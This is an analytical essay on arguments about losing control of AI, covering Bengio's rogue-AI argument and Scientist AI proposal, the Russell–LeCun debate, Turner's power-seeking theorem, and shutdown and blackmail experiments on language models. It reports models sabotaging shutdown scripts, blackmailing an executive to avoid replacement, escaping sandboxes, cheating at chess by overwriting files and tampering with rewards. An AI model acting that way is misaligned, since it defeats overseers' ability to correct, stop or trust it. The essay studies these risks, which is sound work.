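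This shows that researchers can train a useful assistant that doesn't know its goal, in a game far larger than earlier ones, and that such an assistant responds to correction without a special rule telling it to. It is weak evidence about control, because the game has no off switch and the assistant can only move around and place or break blocks. The researchers could also reward the assistant for exactly the right thing because they knew the plan of every house used in training, whereas nobody has such a plan for what a person wants from a doctor or a financial adviser.

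Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to extend the method to language models. Chat messages would be the moves, one model would play a person with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. A coding assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and look for bugs the user hadn't noticed, because hidden tests would decide its reward. Outside coding, however, the reward would depend on the judge model's assessment. The assistant would then again be trained on a fixed and possibly wrong objective, the weakness that Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments exposed.

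## Bengio's conditions for a rogue AI

Russell tries to make a goal-seeking machine safe by keeping it unsure what its goal is, whereas Yoshua Bengio thinks the safest very capable machine would have no goals. Until ChatGPT, Bengio expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years, and he thought it pointless to guard against machines that nobody could yet describe. By 2023 he had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. In May of that year he set out the danger as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims in a blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He answered objections in a sequel, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

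### The argument of 2023

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, perhaps endangering the species or the biosphere. His other definition is of an autonomous goal-directed entity, which sets goals of its own and tries to achieve them. These may be subgoals of a goal that people gave it. The argument then runs:

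- Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible, because brains are biological machines.
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would usually end up more intelligent than people, because computers have further technical advantages.
- Claim 1: if both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed.
- Claim 2: such a system would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
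- Claim 3: if both hypotheses hold, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence.

Hypothesis 1 doesn't follow from brains being biological machines, because computers can't do everything biological machines do. A stomach is also a biological machine, for example, but no computer program digests food. Bengio therefore also relies on computational functionalism, the view that intelligence and even consciousness consist of computations that could run on other hardware. His argument requires only the part about intelligence, since a program can plan well or write a persuasive letter whether or not it is conscious.

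Hypothesis 1 also leaves open whether anyone will work out how to build such a machine. When Bengio moves on to hypothesis 2, he restates hypothesis 1 as if it meant that "we understand principles" behind human-level learning, but claim 3 correctly makes that knowledge a condition. The argument therefore includes no date, and Bengio bases his estimate of 5 to 20 years on separate evidence, mainly how fast language models had improved.

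Bengio bases hypothesis 2 on the ability of many copies of a program to pool what each has learned, and on computers' capacity to read far more than any person. He grants that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that current AI lacks. But a brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips draws around a million watts, so engineers can try designs that would need too much power to evolve in a brain. Faster learning would not give a machine the advantage in everything, since it would not shorten a clinical trial, for example. Bengio thinks a machine could be dangerous without such a broad advantage, because a system that had mastered language but not robotics could still pay or manipulate people to act for it.

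Claim 1 combines superintelligence with reinforcement learning, which already produces goal-directed programs. Some people object that a machine's intelligence can't be separated from its goals, so nobody could give it a bad goal instead. Bengio answers that people often take on new goals at work, and that researchers routinely change the goals of learning programs, for example by making winning at Go a program's only goal. A Go program is weak evidence about a system with broad abilities. But claim 1 requires only that one dangerous combination be feasible, whereas Bostrom's thesis of goal independence covers almost every goal.

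Bengio himself says that claim 2 is "basically a consequence of definitions 1 and 2". A system smarter than everyone is able to do catastrophic harm. Unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid such harm, it could cause it, which makes it potentially rogue by definition. The label would apply even to a superintelligent agent that always behaved well, if nobody could guarantee that it would.

Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm. He considers the objection that such harm is possible but not certain, and that engineers may learn to align these systems. He replies that they haven't yet, and that a large difference in power can amplify a slight misalignment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a similar effect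 for a fixed objective, so his reply is weaker where people can still correct the system.

Claim 3 adds only that builders might fail at alignment, which is easy to accept because researchers have found it difficult for two decades. The conclusion is that somebody could build a machine that could cause a catastrophe, though Bengio points out that he has not claimed that anyone will.

### From "could" to "will"

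To reach a prediction, the argument needs three further premises. Somebody must actually build such a system, its goals must lead it to attempt something catastrophic, and it must succeed. Bengio's post describes several routes by which a rogue system might arise, from malicious builders to competition between companies, and these mostly support the premises about building and attempting. In the sequel, Bengio breaks the whole path into four statements and invites experts to put a probability on each, assuming that society and its regulations don't change much:

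- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate probability of catastrophe is then

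P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Suppose an expert answers 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.9 for D. The chance that B or C happens is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and the result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 3.5%. Raising both B and C to 0.9 increases the result only to about 5%, while lowering D to 0.5 increases it to 17.5%. With these starting answers, the quality of the defences matters far more than the number of reckless or malicious people.

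The formula treats B and C as independent, although lax security would probably make both more likely. Bengio recommends multiplying each expert's answers together and then averaging the results, which can give a very different figure from averaging the answers first. Suppose two experts are sure that B or C will happen. One gives 0.9 both to A and to the failure of the defences, and the other gives 0.1 to both. Their results are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Multiplying their average answers would give 25%.

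Readers can easily mistake the probability of A alone for the probability of disaster. When a published table listed "10 to 50%" as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, Bengio replied that the figure was for superhuman AI. He had taken it from a show of hands at a workshop among reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

### Defenders with strong AI of their own

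Readers of the 2023 post pointed out that it doesn't consider how a rogue AI would fare against everyone else. By the time anybody can build a superhuman rogue AI, other people will probably have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI too. The rogue AI would have to defeat a humanity aided by those systems, which is much harder than defeating the humanity of 2023. Statement D doesn't address this because it covers only existing defences.

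One way to complete the argument is to claim that alignment is so hard that nobody will have an AI they can trust as a defender. Another is to claim that attack is easier than defence. If AI good enough to cause a catastrophe arrives three years before AI good enough to prevent one, the world is exposed for three years even if most developers mean well. A third is to assume that careful developers will hold back while careless ones go ahead.

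Bengio partly accepts the objection, agreeing that a large and varied set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one. He proposes that an international organisation build a safe superhuman AI to defend against rogue AIs. But nobody yet knows how to make such AIs safe. He does not rely much on the idea that careless developers will get ahead, since he expects groups working in secret to have less money and fewer top scientists.

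Bengio mainly worries that somebody could find a better algorithm, run it on the huge computing resources that already exist, and suddenly have a system far more intelligent than any other, with no comparable systems to defend against it. This answers the objection, but it adds a premise the original argument did not need, one close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead. The answer is much weaker if AI improves in small steps across many organisations.

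Two years later, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) gave an answer that doesn't depend on a jump. An AI could secretly prepare a lethal, highly contagious virus and then release it. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it, and the attacker could release more viruses in the meantime.

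The example works because the slow steps are physical, so more intelligence would do little to help defenders speed them up. It shows that one attack could kill a great many people, but not that the attacker would end up in control. Defenders could also act before the release, for instance by using AI to detect new pathogens early or by making the biological materials harder to order. The argument that attackers have the advantage would have to be made separately for computer networks, where a defence can be software that spreads in hours. Bengio and colleagues consider the question unsettled and call for far more work on detecting rogue systems and preparing countermeasures.

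They also offer a reason to act that does not require estimating the probability of catastrophe. Under the precautionary principle, people should not run experiments that might end in catastrophe when the likelihood is unknown. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio compared the case to geoengineering, which people avoid because climate models are not good enough to show that it would do more good than harm. The principle supports caution about building superintelligent agents, but it is less helpful for deciding how much caution is enough or whether slowing down would also delay the defenders.

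### Three ingredients

The 2023 definitions applied to any superintelligent agent without a guarantee of good behaviour. By 2025 the argument had become more specific about what makes a system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of control requires three things together:

- intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it;
- affordances, meaning the actions open to the system;
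- goal-directedness, meaning that the system prefers some states of the world to others and acts accordingly.

They illustrate affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. For goal-directedness, they contrast a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a program trained only to classify things accurately. The classifier has no preference about what the answer should be, but it gains a preference if its designers make one kind of error count double.

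In his talk, Bengio explained that he emphasizes goals because an AI may kill somebody through a small mistake, but eliminating humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long time, perhaps by many AIs, which requires an intention. His account therefore covers a different risk from the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described. It also leaves out the case that worried Dietterich and Horvitz, in which an unintelligent program controlling dangerous equipment does great harm through an ordinary fault.

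The system may also acquire goals that nobody chose. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The reward was correct, but the program had learned to reach the end of the level, which had always coincided with getting the coin. Bengio and colleagues add that a language model trained on human text imitates people, who have goals of their own. In 2022 Russell had attributed the danger to objectives that people specify, and these examples extend his concern to goals that systems acquire in training.

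In 2023 Bengio wrote that current language models had little or no agency. In September 2026, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. These incidents support his view that unwanted goals can emerge from training, but the agents don't meet his definition of a rogue AI, which must be capable of catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity.

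If all three ingredients are necessary, removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Developers could limit intelligence by building narrow systems, though Bengio and colleagues worry that several narrow agents might work together. Limiting affordances is hard because even a system on an isolated computer can influence its operators, and one with internet access can do most of what the head of an organisation does when working remotely. Bengio doubts that anyone will stop capabilities from growing, which leaves goals as the ingredient to remove.

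### How a Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. Its world model produces theories about what causes what. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y.

The system keeps many theories at once and weights each by how well it explains the data and how short it is:

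weight of theory T ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

To answer a question, it averages over the theories, so that

P(Y | X) = the sum over all T of weight(T) × P(Y | X, T)

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and one is two bits longer. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Asked whether a new chemical process will poison a river, the shorter theory gives a probability of 1% and the longer one 60%. A system that trusted only its best theory would answer 1%. The Scientist AI answers 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 12.8%, and a safety rule that rejects anything above 5% would stop the process. The average protects people only if the theory that predicts the danger is among those considered, which is Dietterich's problem of unknown unknowns again.

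The system must also avoid taking human statements at face value. Bengio gives the example of a job applicant who tells the interviewer, "I agree with you." A language model learns to produce such sentences. The Scientist AI would record as fact only that the applicant said it, and would estimate the applicant's real opinion, considering that the applicant may have said it to get the job. He compares current models to actors, trained to imitate and please, and the Scientist AI to a psychologist trying to understand people's behavior.

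Given the data and the initial weights, each question has one correct probability. If training has brought the system close to that probability, the system cannot choose its answer for the effects that answer would have. Getting that close takes an enormous amount of computing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on small, specialised problems.

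Another difficulty is that forecasts can change what they predict. If a trusted system announces a 95% chance of a run on a bank, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, while a forecast of 2% may keep them calm. Each forecast would then come true. One remedy is to ask what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence.

Besides helping scientists and assisting research on more advanced AI, a Scientist AI could guard against untrustworthy agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate were too high. Predicting harm doesn't require any goals, so the guard would have none that could lead it to help the agent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the guard would have to be at least as capable as the agent. Companies are spending heavily on agents, and a guard built by a different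 and largely untried method would have to keep up with them.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A pure predictor can become part of an agent with little extra work. A short program prompts the predictor with "What would a person do next to achieve this goal?", carries out the answer, reports the result and repeats the process. The user supplies the goal and the program supplies the means to act, so all three ingredients are present, although the predictor itself has only one. Bengio conceded this in 2023 and noted that Auto-GPT, a program that called ChatGPT repeatedly, already worked this way. He thought the only reason it wasn't dangerous was that ChatGPT wasn't smarter than people.

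Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the Scientist AI should check each question and answer and refuse the harmful ones. This could prevent misuse by a company's customers, but not by someone who steals the system, or builds one from published instructions, and leaves out the check. They accept that technical measures alone can't deal with such cases and also call for laws and treaties.

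A Scientist AI would make statement C in Bengio's poll less likely to be true, because developers could get useful work from a system without giving it goals. It might also make D more likely by providing a trustworthy guard. It would not affect B, and it could make matters worse by giving a malicious person the intelligence they lack.

Another worry is that goals might appear inside the predictor. A system trained to model the world as well as possible might seem to have reason to seek more computers and avoid interruptions. Bengio replied to a critic that an idealised scientist who only reasons about existing data, and runs no experiments, need not prefer any state of the world to another. That is true of a system whose only task is to fit fixed data, but it leaves open whether training would produce such a system. His research group took up this question in 2026.

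### LawZero's theorem of 2026

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada has since committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million to the Scientist AI project, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. The main result so far is a theoretical paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

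Its central requirement is that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers must not even choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after deployment, since that could favour a version that makes its own forecasts come true.

The question is then how likely such training is to produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if, even with a guardrail in place, using it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set threshold. They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how well they score in training, and prove that

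probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The overall bound holds because the chance of danger is at most C × R whichever band training ends in.

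The safety case therefore depends on C and R being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not fully prove. They expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. If a plan had to pass 40 safety checks, and a predictor's errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all 40 went the wrong way would be about one in a trillion. But the errors of neural networks are often correlated. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could make all 40 checks fail together, making R much larger. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors, though they allow that a feature training does favour might happen to be correlated with danger.

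LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), described the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". Some of those conditions are demanding. The developers must start from neutral initial weights and from data that nobody has chosen in order to cause harm. They must also separate facts from reported claims throughout the training data. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for this step but give no finished algorithm. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes about hazards that the data don't reveal.

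The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of the added program. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, attacks through cleverly written questions, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Yet such agents are part of Bengio's longer-term plan. He told the World Economic Forum in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting) that he eventually hopes to build systems that act in the world but have an internal inhibition against violating people's wishes. In the meantime, he wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, as CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers"*.

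## Why an AI with a harmless goal might seek control

Russell, Hinton and Bengio argue that staying switched on, acquiring resources and controlling its surroundings would help a capable system achieve even an ordinary goal. Omohundro made the same argument in 2008, and researchers now call these aims instrumental subgoals. The argument is part of why Bengio wants to build machines without goals. Russell's case against fixed objectives also depends on it, because a faulty objective does limited damage while people can still stop the machine.

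### Three versions of the step

Russell's version concerns a robot that fetches coffee. In 2019 he described it as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards that follow. The robot's only reward is for fetching the coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that "switches off" the person.

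Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will intervene. Leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best policy is to press the button. That would still be true if the chance were one in a million. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

In his 2023 post, Bengio defined an autonomous system as one that can set its own subgoals. He expected such a system to naturally adopt the subgoal of understanding and controlling its environment, because doing so helps with many different goals. In one of his examples, an AI turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure to pursue its task better. In another, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks works out that it needs more experience and data, and treats the enemy's people as obstacles.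 He thought the most dangerous system would be one whose main goal was to survive and reproduce, and he warned researchers not to design survival instincts into AI.

Hinton predicted in August 2025 that smart AI systems "will very quickly develop two subgoals", staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). The article also cited a study that found AI capable of scheming against people's objectives, and another in which AI programs cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. The chess result is better evidence of reward hacking than of self-preservation, since the programs' goal was to win.

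The three men also differ about where the main goal comes from. Russell blames objectives that people specify badly, and Bengio also blames goals that a system picks up in training. Hinton's forecast depends less on where the goal comes from than on the system being smart enough to work out what would help achieve it.

All three co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which contains a version of the argument they could all accept. An autonomous system with an undesirable goal could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. It might learn these strategies from people or develop them independently. This is weaker than Hinton's forecast because it describes only what such systems could do. The paper also points out that AI systems won't need to plot for influence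 if companies, governments and armies hand it to them to keep up with competitors.

### The debate of 2019

In 2019 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with that drive. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell, Bengio and others replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments.

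Russell responded with the coffee robot, which presses the button without any drive to dominate. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He made five replies:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
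- Designers would put safeguards into the objective.
- They would also include a way of adding to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, even by something far less intelligent, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

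The reply about the delivered coffee works for a single errand but not for an open-ended task. Elliot Olds, another participant, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

Designers can easily penalise the robot in the coffee example for pressing the button. With a penalty of 0.05, pressing it is worth 0.95, and the robot leaves the person alone. But if the person becomes 10% likely to intervene, leaving them alone is worth only 0.90, and the robot goes back to pressing the button. A penalty of 100 would prevent that, but the robot could still lock the door or cover its own switch, so the designers would need to penalise those actions too.

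Zador objected to Russell that killing people would almost never be a robot's best plan, because they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador's objection therefore weakens the claim that a robot would kill people much more than the claim that people would lose control of it.

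The debaters also disagreed about whether competent people would make such mistakes. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that weren't aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, for example by maximising clicks on social media. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier.

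Russell and LeCun both thought the Facebook example helped their case. Russell saw a company that had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people, while LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that was corrected in the ordinary way. The example supports them both, because the mistake happened and people fixed it. But Facebook's software had no means of stopping the engineers from changing it. When LeCun proposes updating objectives, he assumes that people will still be able to do so when a machine has a reason to prevent it, which is the point in dispute.

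LeCun also claimed that nobody could create a threat to humanity's existence without designing it as one. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He argued that fossil-fuel companies, built to maximise profit, had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully against action on it, though nobody had set out to endanger humanity. The companies did resist correction, but they consist of people who have their own reasons to protect their income. LeCun thought the failure to control companies and governments was a more immediate existential threat than AI.

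He also suggested that a powerful AI could set the objectives of another. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces outputs such as fake photographs and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network optimises against it, the second network ends up producing the same output over and over. He concluded that research on learned objectives still needed much more work.

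LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals must be much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate. But an orangutan that lives and feeds alone has little to gain from dominating others, so its behaviour also fits Russell's account.

Each side conceded some points. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard, that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be open to change. This is close to Russell's complaint about fixed objectives. Zador agreed that alignment was important and unsolved. Russell acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset its system, and Bengio granted that people have much more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. LeCun thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that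 was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that a 99.9% chance of solving alignment would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun, who now heads AMI Labs, has not moved closer to the others' views. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable", according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes that should have contained them were leaky and badly designed.

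This diagnosis answers Russell less well than it seems to, since the coffee robot also does exactly what its designers asked. In 2019 LeCun thought only incompetent designers would fail to provide safeguards, but by his own account some of the richest AI companies have now provided bad ones. Better containment might well have prevented these incidents, as he says, but his argument also depends on people building it reliably.

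LeCun's remedy is to build drives into AI systems. In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, LeCun considered empathy and submission to humans the two essential guardrails, and called such built-in objectives the AI equivalent of instincts. The Decoder lists simpler rules he had in mind, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

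LeCun has argued that machines need no drives, but he now proposes giving them some. The blog post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his design for an autonomous machine, in which the possible built-in drives include keeping a full supply of energy and influencing the state of the world. Both look like the subgoals that worry Russell, though here a designer would put them in on purpose. Another possible drive rewards the machine for perceiving joy in nearby people. As in Bostrom's example of the sponsor, a capable machine might find ways of producing joy that people would not want.

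In a conversation with Google's James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain, but "we will still be their boss". In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system can suddenly appear, according to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Gradual progress would give people time to find faults in weaker machines, but it would not remove the incentive in Russell's example, which doesn't depend on how quickly the robot became capable.

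### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, thought the 2019 debaters had missed the main question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system would learn to seek it, given a particular environment and some beliefs about which objective the system might have. Russell had described one environment in which disabling a person is optimal, and Zador had guessed that such environments are extremely rare.

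*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) gives a partial answer. In a small example of the idea, an agent can either let itself be switched off or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different permanent outcome. Counting being switched off, there are four possible outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to them in 24 ways, each representing a different goal. Being off has the highest reward in only six of these. For the other 18, the best policy is to stay on and walk through one of the doors. With 99 doors, staying on would be best for 99 of every 100 goals.

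Turner and his co-authors proved a general version of this for environments with a symmetry in which the outcomes available after one choice include several copies of those available after another. They define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If the rewards in the example are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of three doors is worth 0.75. The room therefore gives the agent more power, and entering it is the better choice for most goals.

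The theorem concerns agents that follow the best possible policy and know their environment completely. Its clearest results apply to agents that give heavy weight to distant rewards, because an agent that doesn't might take a small reward now and ignore the doors. The example also treats being off as a single outcome, but the world carries on after a machine stops, and the agent's goal could depend on what happens then. Keeping options open need not harm anyone, and it leads to a loss of human control only in an environment where people's choices limit the agent's.

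A larger gap is that the theorem counts conceivable goals, while developers choose which goals to train for. If developers give the highest reward for shutting down on request, the best policy is to shut down, however many other options the machine has. LeCun's safeguards amount to choosing from the minority of goals that make a machine easy to stop. The theorem shows that this minority can be small, which is a reason to choose carefully, but it doesn't show how often developers would choose a goal outside it.

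The objection to applying Russell's argument to language models also applies here, since a trained network doesn't necessarily have its reward as a goal. Turner later made this point himself in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He and Prasad Tadepalli also extended the theorem to some systems that don't choose optimally, but the extension doesn't establish which goals training tends to produce.

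LeCun had made a similar objection in 2019. He told Russell that AI systems of that time learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective, so they couldn't invent new strategies for achieving it. This is less true of today's agents, which receive a task in words and work out many steps towards it. Researchers can test whether these agents treat being switched off as an obstacle.

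### Shutdown tests on language models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known test in 2025. A language model worked through a series of simple maths problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would shut down if it continued, and it was able to find and alter the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the instructions didn't mention allowing it, and in 7 of 100 with an explicit instruction to allow it.

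In a larger study that September, Palisade found that some models hardly ever interfered with shutdown, while one model, under one set of instructions, did so 97% of the time. Models resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown was clear and emphatic, and more when the prompt told them that they would never run again. The researchers were surprised that models disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

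Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had offered a simpler explanation that July. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, sabotage disappeared in the models they tested. On this reading, the sabotage came from the models resolving ambiguous instructions in favour of the task, not from a drive to survive.

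Ambiguity explains much of the behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain the effect of the system prompt. It also doesn't explain the effect of warning the model that it will never run again, since a shutdown stops it from finishing the remaining problems whether or not anyone restarts it later. That warning may have prompted the model to imitate the many stories in its training text about machines that fear being switched off.

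Imitation is an even more natural explanation for another 2025 experiment. Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. Instructions not to do such things made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Those statements may not show whether the model had actually detected a test.

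Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways of achieving their goals, and said it knew of no such case in ordinary use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared such research to the studies of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed apes had learned language. They criticised it for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper control conditions and describing models in terms suited to human minds. A 96% blackmail rate in a story written to invite blackmail is weak evidence of how often it would happen in an office.

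A model that role-plays a threatened machine can do real damage if it is connected to real email, but the likely remedy depends on whether it is role-playing. If models resist shutdown because of a prompt's wording or the stories they have read, developers can change the wording and train on different examples. If models resist because they are pursuing a task competently, the resistance should survive such changes and grow as models get better at planning. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by giving the shutdown warning after the model has finished its last problem. LeCun's first reply implies that a model with no goal beyond the task would then accept shutdown.

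The evidence so far best supports a conditional version of the step from a harmless goal to seeking control, close to Russell's. A system that is working towards a result and can reach its own off switch will sometimes treat the switch as an obstacle unless its instructions clearly rule that out. The evidence falls short of Hinton's forecast because many models seldom resisted shutdown, wording changed the rates enormously, and none of these tests showed a model seeking control beyond its immediate task. It also counts against LeCun's confidence that safeguards are simple, because some models trained to follow instructions still disabled a shutdown that they had been explicitly told to allow.

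## Malicious builders, reward tampering and competition

In his 2023 post, Bengio described three ways people could lose control of AI besides a machine seeking control to achieve another goal. Somebody could build a dangerous system on purpose, a system could take over the process that rewards it, or competition could lead people to give machines more freedom than anyone can supervise.

### One person with a recipe

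Bengio thought the fastest route to a rogue AI was for someone to build one deliberately. Once the method for building superintelligent agents is public, anyone with the skills and equipment could build one and tell it to destroy humanity. He listed anger over injustice, racial hatred, conspiracy theories, cults and psychosis among the possible motives. Such people already exist, but they are somewhat rare and usually lack the means to cause a catastrophe.

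Rarity protects people less as access spreads. Suppose that in a given year, one in a million of those who could obtain such a system would use it for mass murder. If N people can obtain one, the chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

This is about 0.1% for 1,000 people and more than 99.99% for ten million.

Bengio proposed ways to lower both numbers. Banning autonomous systems more capable than GPT-4 would keep N small, and reducing poverty and injustice and improving education and mental health care would leave fewer people wanting to kill. In the example with ten million people, halving the share of would-be killers lowers the chance only to 99.3%, so restricting access matters far more. Bengio rejected the most extreme way of restricting access, a worldwide dictatorship that watches every citizen, because he expected it to focus on keeping power and doubted that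 it would prevent rogue AI.

The argument depends on the system becoming cheap to build or run. Bengio contrasted such a system with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge amounts of money and expertise and destroys one city or region. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper and open-source programmers to keep releasing capable models. Training the most powerful systems still takes billion-dollar supercomputers, but somebody who steals or downloads a finished model avoids that cost.

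The argument also assumes the system will do what the malicious person asks. Bengio pointed out that users had found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months, and that almost anyone could state a goal in ordinary language. The system might misunderstand the goal, but destruction requires less precision than a helpful task such as curing a disease. An AI that misunderstands an order to kill a million people may still kill a million others.

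Even then, the attack has to succeed against defenders who have strong AI of their own, which is hard unless attacking is much easier than defending.

### Addicts and lobbyists

The older name for reward tampering, wireheading, comes from experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable electric current into its brain. The animal spent all its time pressing the lever and eventually died because it stopped eating and drinking. Bengio explained that evolution gave animals pleasure and pain as rough guides to survival, and that the wire produces pleasure without helping the animal survive. He feared that an AI that found a similar shortcut might put continued reward above everything else, including any rules against harming people.

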